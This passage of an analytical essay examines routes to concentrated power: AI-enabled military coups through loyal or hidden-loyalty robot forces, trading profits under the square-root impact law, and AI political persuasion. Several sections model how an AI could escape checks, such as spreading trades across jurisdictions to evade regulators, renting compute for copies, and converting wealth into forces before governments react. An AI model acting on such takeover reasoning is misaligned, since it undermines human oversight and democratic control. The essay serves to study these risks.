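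Making public information more reliable hardly changed the simulated success rate. This is not strong evidence against Singh, because an index of a country's information quality does not measure how well a particular general bluffs on the night of a coup. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to the theory behind global games.

### Ranking countries and dating coups

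Researchers have had more success identifying countries at risk. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by master's students, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was more than six times as important as the next-best predictor. A coup in the previous five years raised the estimated risk by about ten percentage points. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022. The model rated its risk that year as high, partly because nine of the ten most similar past cases had led to coups.

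The students conclude that a model can identify dangerous conditions but not the exact timing of a coup. Their model estimated Haiti's risk in 2024 at only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, weeks before what they count as a coup. That was unusually high for Haiti, so they suggest also looking for sudden rises in risk. One case cannot establish how many false alarms this would produce. Haiti is also a doubtful example, because armed gangs did much to force the prime minister out, and Powell and Thyne count only attempts from inside the state as coups.

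Researchers haven't agreed on a list of causes of coups either. They have proposed about a hundred, and *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016) tested 66 of them in more than three million versions of a statistical model because there was no standard model.

Even a good model would give many false alarms because coups are rare. Since 1950, there have been about 491 attempts in 12,000 country-years, or roughly 4 per cent a year. Suppose that six of 150 countries will have an attempt next year, and that a model flags 80 per cent of those six and 10 per cent of the others. The model would flag about five countries correctly and 14 wrongly. A flagged country would have a 25 per cent chance of an attempt during the year, about six times the average, but only about 0.5 per cent in any given week.

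Outsiders will probably always find it difficult to predict the week of a coup, because plotters hide the date and the government would arrest them if it found out. The plotters choose the date, but they need to know whether particular commanders will join, obey or hesitate, and a model built from national statistics cannot be used to predict this.

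## Whether automated forces remove the need for human supporters

Machines might one day replace some of the commanders whose choices are so hard to predict during a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Both are far beyond the systems that existed when they published the report in April 2025.

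Human forces limit a ruler because they can overthrow the government, let others overthrow it, or refuse particular orders, as Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Paine describes the resulting dilemma for dictators in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. They need soldiers to defeat uprisings, but the same soldiers can stage a coup or stand aside while the crowd wins. Obedient machines might free a ruler from this dilemma.

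### Replacing officers, officials and workers

Forethought identifies three risk factors. First, AI systems in the army or government could be openly loyal to a single leader. In one of its scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Second, AI systems could have hidden loyalties to someone outside the chain of command. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has.

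Loyal machines would reduce the need for officers most directly, since a general with robot battalions would not need colonels to cooperate. Exclusive access might do the same without the army's cooperation, since a small group could hack the army's robots or secretly build its own, with no human workers to report the project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that hacking an automated army would be unusually attractive because the attacker could take control of the army as well as disable it.

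Officials and workers have also defeated coups. In Germany in March 1920, the leaders of the Kapp putsch held Berlin but gave up within five days, after civil servants refused to cooperate and millions of workers went on strike. On AXRP, Davidson cited a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. But the AI would have to run power stations, hospitals and ports as well as offices, so strikes would probably remain effective for some time after the first robot battalions appeared.

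A plotter might not need to automate most of the army. Davidson argued that in a confused constitutional crisis, 10 per cent of the machines being loyal would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing. If the rest fought back, the loyal machines would be outnumbered nine to one, and by Lanchester's formula each would have to be 81 times as effective as an opposing machine. Loyal machines could therefore replace the plotter's active supporters, but the plot would still depend on other forces not resisting. A reader of Roff (2016) made a similar point in *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, suggesting that autonomous weapons might only reduce the size of the loyal force a regime needs to survive.

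Human soldiers might decline to intervene on principle. Kori Schake, a historian of civil-military relations, argues that American soldiers should do nothing during a constitutional crisis, because restraining the president is a job for courts and legislatures. Schake wants to keep soldiers from taking sides in politics, so the advice may not extend to robots attacking Congress. But a careful plotter would try to make the attack look like an ordinary political dispute.

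### Many choices become one

Replacing officers with robots that all run the same software would make a coup depend on one uncertain fact, whether that software obeys the plotter, rather than on a predictable aggregate. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 cooperate is only about 12 per cent. If 20 robot units take their place and their shared software has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance of success is 90 per cent, because either every unit obeys or none does.

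The plotter's odds are far better, but not because the units' responses average out. The correlation between the units is 1, so adding more of them would not make the result any more certain. The result now depends on a single particular, how this version of the software responds to an illegal order. The example exaggerates the change, because real commanders watch one another and are not independent. Davidson also warns that replacing soldiers one for one with robots is a simplification. A real force might have hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it could be very hard for one person to gain control of them all.

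The plotter can also test software more easily than a colonel's loyalty. A colonel who hears about the plot may report it, but the plotter can give a private copy of the software thousands of hypothetical orders and see how it responds. Forethought suggests that a head of state could also ask AI advisers whether the army's systems were loyal enough to support a coup. These tests would let the plotter rehearse part of a step that otherwise allows only one attempt, although the copy might behave differently from the machines used in a real coup.

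### Decisions made before the coup

The main reply to Forethought's argument is that somebody has to create the obedient army. Officials decide which machines to buy, whom the machines must obey, who tests them and how many companies supply them, and any of these decisions could make the plan fail. Davidson accepts much of this. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that an admiral might persuade robot soldiers to side against the president. Davidson thought the people who buy the robots and set up their software would be better placed to change whom the robots obey. A government that automates its army will, in the process, settle how the army behaves in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody means to.

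These earlier decisions differ from the choices officers face during a coup. The numbers of people in the table are rough guesses.

| | Officers during a coup | People who create the automated force |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A few dozen commanders near the capital | Hundreds of legislators, buyers, testers and engineers, though a few may control software that every machine runs |
| Time to decide | Hours | Years |
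| Reversibility | Officers can change sides until the outcome is clear, but failed plotters rarely get another chance | A new law or software update can reverse most decisions, until whoever commands the machines can prevent it |
| Visibility | Officers hide their intentions | Laws and large contracts are mostly public, but code and test results are often secret |

Slow, reversible decisions give opponents years to notice the danger and respond, but they also help a patient plotter, who can lose an argument about procurement without going to prison and try again. Suppose that a president has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting a rule that makes military robots obey the president above all else. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in eight years is 57 per cent. Opponents could repeal the rule the following year, but only if the president had not yet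 received enough robots to ignore them.

A head of state could also do all this openly. Davidson thinks a president might argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief as today's drones do, and that current law might permit it. Company leaders would have more to hide and might not know until very late whether their plan would work.

The plotter would therefore need fewer predictions about individuals on a particular night but would still need years of political success beforehand. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the figure "very made up". The reasoning included two uncertain steps, roughly that somebody attempts something this egregious and that the technology works. Davidson gave each a 40 per cent chance, which makes 16 per cent for both. The combined chance would be 4 per cent if each step had a 20 per cent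 chance, and 36 per cent if each had a 60 per cent chance.

### Whether soldiers refuse and machines obey

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. Some legal scholars and defence writers think this check is already weak. Ellen Nohle's *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that American military law bars soldiers from refusing some orders that exceed the president's war powers. It also cites research finding that ordinary people tend to obey even when the law doesn't require it. War on the Rocks adds that only the most senior officers have some room to resist illegal orders.

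If most soldiers would obey anyway, replacing them with machines removes less protection than Forethought fears. But a few refusals can be enough to stop a seizure of power. When South Korea's president sent soldiers into the National Assembly in 2024, their commander held back, and lawmakers voted to lift martial law. Obedient robots might have cleared the chamber in time to prevent that vote.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the other half of the premise. It argues that machines cannot feel loyalty, honour or a willingness to sacrifice themselves, so "machine loyalty" is "no loyalty at all", and autonomous agents might break the law or undermine the regime that uses them. A plotter needs only obedience, so the lack of feeling matters little, but a ruler who doubts the machines' reliability would be foolish to dismiss the human guards. Unreliability protects the public only if the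 ruler notices it. Davidson points out that a president could seize power with machines that merely seem obedient, and then lose it to them.

### How much governments had automated by late 2026

Armed forces still depend heavily on people. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill from November, would provide $56.1 billion for Army personnel, $42.9 billion for Navy personnel and $17.6 billion for Marine Corps personnel. These sums are about 11 per cent of the bill's $1.07 trillion total, before counting the Air Force. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and roughly two million federal civilian employees, and no president could yet replace either group with machines.

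These figures do not show how many weapons can select and attack targets on their own. Any count would depend on the definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on one. A human in the chain of command may also contribute little. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI might choose targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

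Militaries are under pressure to automate more. President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the president requested for areas that include drones and defences against them. It also criticises the military for being slow to buy new technology and to learn from recent wars. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that competition will persuade military leaders that machines should replace human operators, because machines are faster and may be cheaper. It suggests that countries might each insist that their adversaries keep people in control.

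American policy (Directive 3000.09) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a more detailed version that a Senate committee approved in June. It would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and shut them down, and that the systems record how they select targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems worked, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

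Rules like these are meant to keep people in control of machines, not to prevent one person from controlling too many of them. A president who personally commanded 100,000 robots could supervise them, shut them down and accept responsibility for what they did. The draft also requires the systems to comply with the law, which would help if they could recognise and refuse illegal orders. The same bill would create a robotics command to train autonomous forces and use them in operations. That might make the forces more effective, but it could also put more of them under the same few officers.

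### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought's proposals deal with the concentration of command more directly. Small groups of machines could report to different junior officers, so a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several senior people, and perhaps a court could veto it. If five officials must approve and each independently has an even chance of refusing, an illegal order gets through about 3 per cent of the time. The protection is much weaker if the leader can replace those who refuse. In 1973, two senior Justice Department officials refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor and left office, but a third carried it out.

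Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, so that no single company's systems could carry out a coup. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the machines, and each company's machines independently have a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would let a plotter take control. The chance that all three have such a flaw is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. Using several suppliers therefore works as a safeguard only if the other machines would resist. If they would do nothing, and a third of the machines is enough for a coup, as Davidson's 10 per cent example implies, having more suppliers could make a coup easier.

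That condition affects another proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. A complete ban on domestic use would prevent the loyal machines from acting during a coup. Forethought avoids this by allowing autonomous weapons to fight hostile AI systems at home, while leaving human rebels to the human army. Davidson also suggests putting two companies' AI systems in each robot, one to control it and one that can shut it down. A plotter would then need to control both systems or disable the off-switch.

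A single company's refusal is also less likely to stop a government that has several suppliers. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* recounts that Anthropic declined in February 2026 to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. If three suppliers each independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous request, the chance that at least one would agree would be 66 per cent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that armed forces be able to replace any supplier's model and keep rules such as authorisation thresholds in their own systems. This would protect an elected government from its suppliers, but it would also remove an obstacle for a government planning a coup.

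Training military AI to follow the law might cause a different problem by making a bad government too stable. Filan raised this concern and pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that a simple rule to follow the law might lock in too much, and suggested that AI might instead predict how judges acting in good faith would decide. That would give the AI more discretion, which armies may be reluctant to allow.

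Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It still expects them to help, because some leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also recommends that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, so a plotter who rehearsed on the army's own software would risk being reported.

### Testing whether a few people could command an army

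The best evidence would be how many people must cooperate for a large automated force to act, and how many could stop it. Armies could test this in exercises where one team tries to direct thousands of machines while others, such as technicians, communications staff and junior commanders, withhold their help. If the machines stopped within hours, the team would still need human supporters. If three people could keep them operating for a month, Forethought's argument would be much stronger.

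The role of the people who can refuse matters as much as their number. Suppose that 10,000 machines need 500 technicians. If a fifth of the technicians walked out, the plotter might still have 8,000 working machines, and could plan for this loss without knowing which technicians would leave. But an officer who held the only authorisation code could stop all 10,000 machines by withholding it. That officer would be a pivotal particular, whose decision the plotter would still need to predict or control despite automation.

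Exercises should also include illegal orders, with outside teams checking whether the machines refuse them and whether the off-switches work. Even good results would apply only to the software tested, since an update could change how every machine behaves. Governments would probably keep many of the results secret, but outsiders could still track whether laws limited how many machines one person could command, and whether those limits remained in force through the first crisis in which a leader wanted them removed.

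## How much money a statistical trading edge can make

An actor that still needed human supporters might try to pay for their support, and it could raise the money by trading in financial markets. Trading is the clearest case of profit from averages, since a firm can misjudge nearly half of its trades and still make money almost every day. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 trades a day, each of which gains 0.05 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. About 48 per cent of the trades lose money, but if the trades are independent, about 94 per cent of days are profitable. A correlation of 0.01 between the trades would reduce this to 68 per cent, so firms try to cancel out influences that the trades share, for example by betting on one bank's shares and against another's.

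### How much to stake

Even a reliable edge can ruin a trader who stakes too much. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on favourable bets to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The version for investments uses two numbers: μ, the expected excess return (the return above that of a safe deposit), and σ, the volatility, or standard deviation, of that return. If the trader stakes a fraction f of their wealth, it grows faster than the safe deposit by about

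fμ − f²σ²/2

The first term is the expected gain. The second arises because a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good: losing 50 per cent and then gaining 50 per cent leaves only 75 per cent of the original money. Growth is fastest at

f = μ/σ²

and is then about μ²/2σ². A value of f above 1 means trading with borrowed money.

For an even-money bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning, μ is 0.02 and σ is almost 1, so the best stake is 2 per cent of wealth. At that stake, ten thousand bets typically multiply the player's money about sevenfold. A player who stakes 4 per cent each time typically ends up where they started, and one who stakes 10 per cent loses almost everything, even though the odds are favourable on every bet.

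The rule works only if the trader knows μ and σ. Someone who thinks μ is twice its true value will stake twice the right amount, which reduces growth to zero. Cautious traders may therefore stake half the rule's amount, which still gives three-quarters of the maximum growth.

Calculating growth from μ and σ alone assumes that a trader can invest a trillion dollars on the same terms as a thousand, so the results are unrealistic for very large sums. If μ is twice σ over a year, wealth grows more than sevenfold annually. At that rate, a trader who started with $1 million would have more than a year's world output in under ten years, using the figure of $123.6 trillion for 2026 in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

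### Why large orders cost more

A trader who wants $1 billion of a company's shares cannot buy them all at the current price. The cheapest sellers run out first, and other traders may notice the demand and raise their prices. On average, an order of value Q, in a market with daily trading volume V, moves the price by about

Yσ√(Q/V)

Here σ is the asset's daily volatility and Y is a constant near 1. If σ is 2 per cent, buying 1 per cent of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.2 per cent, and buying 4 per cent raises it by about 0.4 per cent.

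The evidence for this square-root law is unusually good for a law about human behaviour. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) examined every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 samples of heavily traded shares, the exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method, and the constant averaged 0.84. When they measured the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders, it averaged 0.493, and the individual estimates varied about as much as they would by chance alone. An AI therefore shouldn't expect to avoid the law by trading more skilfully.

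Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. A square root fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. But Vasaikar had no account records, so he reconstructed the large orders from anonymous trades. The estimate of the law's coefficient, Y, was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Researchers don't agree on why the law holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

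To find the most profitable order, suppose the trader's forecasts are worth e per dollar traded before any effect on the price, and that the whole order pays the final price. The profit is

eQ − YσQ√(Q/V)

Quadrupling the order quadruples the first term but multiplies the second by eight, so beyond a certain size each additional dollar loses money. The best size is

Q = V(2e/3Yσ)²

At this size, the price movement uses up two-thirds of the edge. The remaining third gives a profit of

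4Ve³/(27Y²σ²)

The table applies these formulas to a market where people trade $500 billion a day, with σ at 2 per cent, Y at 1 and 250 trading days a year.

| Edge per dollar traded | Best order per day | Profit per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $560 million | $185,000 | $46 million |
| 0.2% | $2.2 billion | $1.5 million | $370 million |
| 0.5% | $14 billion | $23 million | $5.8 billion |
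| 1% | $56 billion | $185 million | $46 billion |

Some of the simplifications make these profits too low. The formula applies the final price to the whole order, but the early part trades at better prices. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that the price movement also follows a square root while the order is under way, which makes the average cost two-thirds of the final movement and the best possible profit 2.25 times as large. The formula also allows only one order a day, but a trader with several good forecasts could trade again because the effect of each order fades afterwards, as *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found in Tokyo data. If Y were 0.34, as in Vasaikar's corrected estimate, every profit in the table would be almost nine times as large.

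Other simplifications make the profits too high. The formula leaves out fees and the cost of selling the shares later. If selling moved the price as much as buying did, the best profit would fall by three quarters. The table also treats the market as a single asset. Profit is proportional to V, so dividing the $500 billion among thousands of shares could give the same total. But that would require the trader to have the same edge in every share, and orders for one share not to move the prices of others. The dollar figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

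### Medallion and the size of funds

Medallion, the most famous trading fund, has restricted its own size for decades. It belongs to the American firm Renaissance Technologies and uses statistical models to make thousands of short-term trades. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. Its investors received less, because the fees eventually reached 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits. Fortune (2024) puts the return after fees at almost 40 per cent a year up to 2023. Medallion is secretive, and the earlier figures became public through a book, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust.

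The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees, according to a summary by LeCompte. Nobody could have earned this, because Medallion returned its profits to investors every year instead of letting them reinvest. Its founder, Jim Simons, also stopped accepting new money in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. Simons said the fund could manage only so much money before its trades moved markets too far, according to BloombergQuint's *Jim Simons Reveals Clues to Medallion Fund's Unrivaled Run*.

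BloombergQuint puts Medallion's size at about $10 billion, while Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives $3.5 billion. At 66 per cent a year, $10 billion would grow to more than a year's world output in 19 years, but a fund that stays at $10 billion earns $6.6 billion a year at that rate, close to the table's figure for an edge of 0.5 per cent. Renaissance had about $45 billion in other funds, which accepted outside money, used longer-term strategies and earned lower returns. If the firm had known how to invest that money as profitably as Medallion's, it would presumably have done so.

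In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green modelled skilled managers who accept everyone's money. Investors move money to the managers with the best past returns, but a larger fund has higher trading costs. Suppose a manager could beat the market by 4 per cent with a tiny fund, each additional $1 billion reduces this by one percentage point, and the fee is 2 per cent. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $2 billion. It then beats the market by 2 per cent before fees, but the fee equals that gain, so investors do no better than they would elsewhere. The manager collects $40 million a year.

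In the model, a fund with ordinary returns may have a skilled manager, because the manager's skill increases the fund's size and fees rather than its returns. A high percentage return is also a poor guide to how much money a strategy can make. An AI that turned $10,000 into $20,000 in a month would have shown very little about whether it could turn $10 billion into $20 billion.

### Trading revenue and spending on AI

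Large trading firms give a better idea of the dollar amounts. The table compares their latest full-year trading revenue with AI companies' spending and world output.

| | $ billion | Share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities, 2025 | 12.2 | 0.01% |
| Hudson River Trading, 2025 | 12.3 | 0.01% |
| Jane Street, 2025 | 39.6 | 0.03% |
| All non-bank trading firms, 2025 | 114 | 0.09% |
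| Banks' trading, 2025 | 260.7 | 0.2% |
| Capital spending by five AI companies, 2026 | up to 828 | 0.7% |
| World output, 2026 | 123,600 | 100% |

The industry totals come from Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026), and the figure for Hudson River comes from another Hedgeweek report. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up the planned spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, most of which goes on data centres, chips and similar infrastructure. The total could be 21 times Jane Street's 2025 revenue.

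Revenue overstates what a firm has left to spend. Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, roughly half its revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Some of the revenue also doesn't come from a statistical edge. Of the $114 billion, only $30.2 billion came from market-making, in which a firm continually offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between its two prices. The rest came from firms trading and investing their own capital, including some large gains on shares in AI companies.

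Jane Street's results in 2026 show the difference between many small bets and a few big ones. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm had made more than $40 billion by mid-August, despite losing about $15 billion in July. According to eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*, up to $7 billion of the loss came from its stake in one hedge fund, Situational Awareness, and about $8 billion came from reducing its other AI investments. Meanwhile, a partner wrote that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

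Situational Awareness had bet heavily on AI. When the price of its investments fell, its lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell Citadel a large part of its stock holdings. A trader who correctly predicts a long-term trend can still lose this way, because lenders may not wait for the trend to resume. The Kelly rule limits borrowing partly for this reason, although its simplest version leaves out the lender's right to end the bet early.

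### AI traders in live markets

The public results of AI traders have mostly been poor. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is a report by the operators of two fleets of AI agents on how their own systems performed. In February and March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and agents running the Chinese model Qwen traded twelve speculative tokens for 21 days. Only 16.2 per cent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. The test was harsh because each trade cost 2.3 per cent in fees, more than twice the largest edge in the table of profits above.

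The second fleet traded cryptocurrency futures from June, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. Over four days in August, its agents profited on 41 per cent of their completed trades, while a comparable group of amateur traders profited on 50 per cent. The fleet would have lost money even without fees. Of the positions the agents closed, 43 per cent were up at least 3 per cent at some point within a day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss.

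The agents also did not follow the Kelly rule. They typically borrowed enough to hold positions of five times their stake in both calm and turbulent markets, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most turbulent group as in the calmest. For the same expected return, the rule would have made positions about 32 times smaller in the most turbulent group than in the calmest. A few lines of ordinary software could fix this by limiting an agent's stake. Giving the agents an edge is harder. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations with leading models, they could not detect any difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

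Some earlier tests had better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents could trade profitably in live markets. One gained 41 per cent on Tesla shares, but no agent did best across all the assets. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 models for 50 days in American shares and prediction markets. Models that people rated highly as chatbots were not reliably better traders.

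Fifty days is too short to identify a good trader. If a strategy's annual μ equals its annual σ, which most professional investors would be glad to achieve, it takes about four years for the total profit to reach twice its standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out luck. To reach it in 50 trading days, annual μ would have to be about 4.5 times annual σ. The tests could therefore miss a very good trader or easily mistake a lucky one for a good one. They are also weak evidence about the best private systems, because a firm that owned a profitable AI trader would have every reason to keep it secret.

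### Rivals and the cube of the edge

If one AI can find a profitable pattern, others may find it too. Suppose ten AIs discover the same 0.5 per cent edge in the example market, and each chooses its orders to maximise its own profit given what the others do. Together they would trade about twice as much as a single AI. Each would earn about $675,000 a day, compared with the $23 million one could have made alone. With more rivals, the profit would shrink towards zero.

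AI traders can behave very similarly. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in Barton and colleagues' first fleet bought the same token within an hour. The accounts all ran the same model, so traders that used different models and data would probably behave less alike.

The best reply is that a superintelligence might have a much larger edge than its rivals, and that profit grows with the cube of the edge. Doubling the edge doubles the profit on each dollar and makes the most profitable order four times as large, so total profit rises eightfold. In the table, a 1 per cent edge earns about a thousand times as much as a 0.1 per cent edge, and more in a year than Jane Street's revenue for 2025.

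Because profit grows with the cube of the edge, it falls sharply when rivals catch up. If they find most of a 0.5 per cent edge and leave only 0.1 per cent, the profit falls from $23 million a day to $185,000. The AI's profit therefore depends on how far it is ahead of other traders, who would have AI too.

The edge also has a limit, because nobody can gain more from a price movement than its size. Suppose a trader knew exactly how far every share would move the next day. If these movements follow a bell curve, the cubes of their sizes average about 1.6σ³, and the formula gives an average profit of about 0.24Vσ a day. In the example market, this is $2.4 billion a day, or roughly $590 billion a year. That is about half a per cent of world output, and less than the five companies plan to spend on AI.

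That figure is not a strict maximum. Allowing for the lower price of the early part of each order would more than double it, and the trader could add currencies, bonds and foreign shares. But the orders would average 44 per cent of the day's volume, where the square-root law is much less certain. All the profit would also come from the people on the other side of the trades, who would probably stop trading with someone who was never wrong.

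### Turning profits into power

Exchanges and regulators can also take away a successful trader's profits. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning of nickel trades after the price briefly passed $100,000 a tonne. Jane Street and the hedge fund Elliott sued the exchange and lost. India's securities regulator banned Jane Street from its markets in July 2025, accusing the firm of manipulating a share index, but lifted the ban later that month. Jane Street denied wrongdoing and described the trades as basic index arbitrage (profiting from price differences between an index and its shares), according to *Jane Street Capital*, an encyclopaedia entry on the firm.

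These decisions are particulars, and a trader's statistical models would do little to predict them. An AI could reduce the danger by trading through many companies in many countries, so that no single regulator could stop it. But each company would need directors, banks and brokers, any of whom might ask who was really in charge. The first fleet's accounts avoided brokers by trading on a blockchain, though they traded only about $20 million over three weeks.

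Once the money is safe, some of it could easily be spent on computing. eFinancialCareers reports that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost $2.71 an hour in August 2026. At that price, $5.8 billion would rent about 240,000 of them for a year, enough to run a very large number of AI copies, as Karnofsky imagined. Many companies rent out computers, so a refusal from one would hardly matter, although an order that large would raise the price and attract attention.

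Buying an industrial base would be much harder. Forethought's hypothetical company needed $1 trillion of physical capital before it could try to outgrow the world. Accumulating that much would take more than 170 years at $5.8 billion a year, and 25 years even at Jane Street's 2025 revenue. Persuading investors raises such sums much faster, as the AI companies have shown, and trading profits might help mainly by making an AI look like a good investment.

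Military and political power is even harder to buy. A government can refuse to sell missiles at any price, and a bribed general can keep the money and do nothing, since no court will enforce the agreement. A trader also depends on governments to respect its ownership of its money. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, more than seven times Jane Street's revenue for 2025, and Russia did not get the money back even though it has nuclear weapons. A trader that openly tried to overthrow governments could expect them to freeze its accounts too, so it would have to turn most of its money into computers, factories or loyal forces before they understood what it was doing.

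## What shifting mass opinion can achieve

Governments can freeze a rich actor's accounts, so the actor might try to gain control of a government first. In a democracy, it could do this by persuading voters to elect a candidate who would serve its interests. It would only need to shift the vote totals, so it would not have to predict how any particular person would vote. The shift would have to be large enough to elect the candidate and last until polling day.

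### Conversations in paid surveys

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by about 12 points relative to a control group. An earlier version of GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message.

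These points do not measure how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees with the statement and would presumably still vote against it.

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already had firm opinions of Trump. Nature Asia notes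 that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might get different results.

By 2026, AI could beat professional persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. This is evidence that trained people are not close to the limit of persuasion, though nobody in these experiments had to act seriously against their own interests.

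AI also did better than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked people whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees charged to state residents. A conversation with AI raised the share in favour by 20 percentage points, while a short video raised it by 14. These figures do measure changed answers, but on an issue most participants had probably thought about much less than their choice of president.

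### More claims and more errors

AI's main advantage seems to be that it can produce many relevant claims very quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

In the later contest, AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. More facts don't help every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

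The methods that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, about 81 per cent of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

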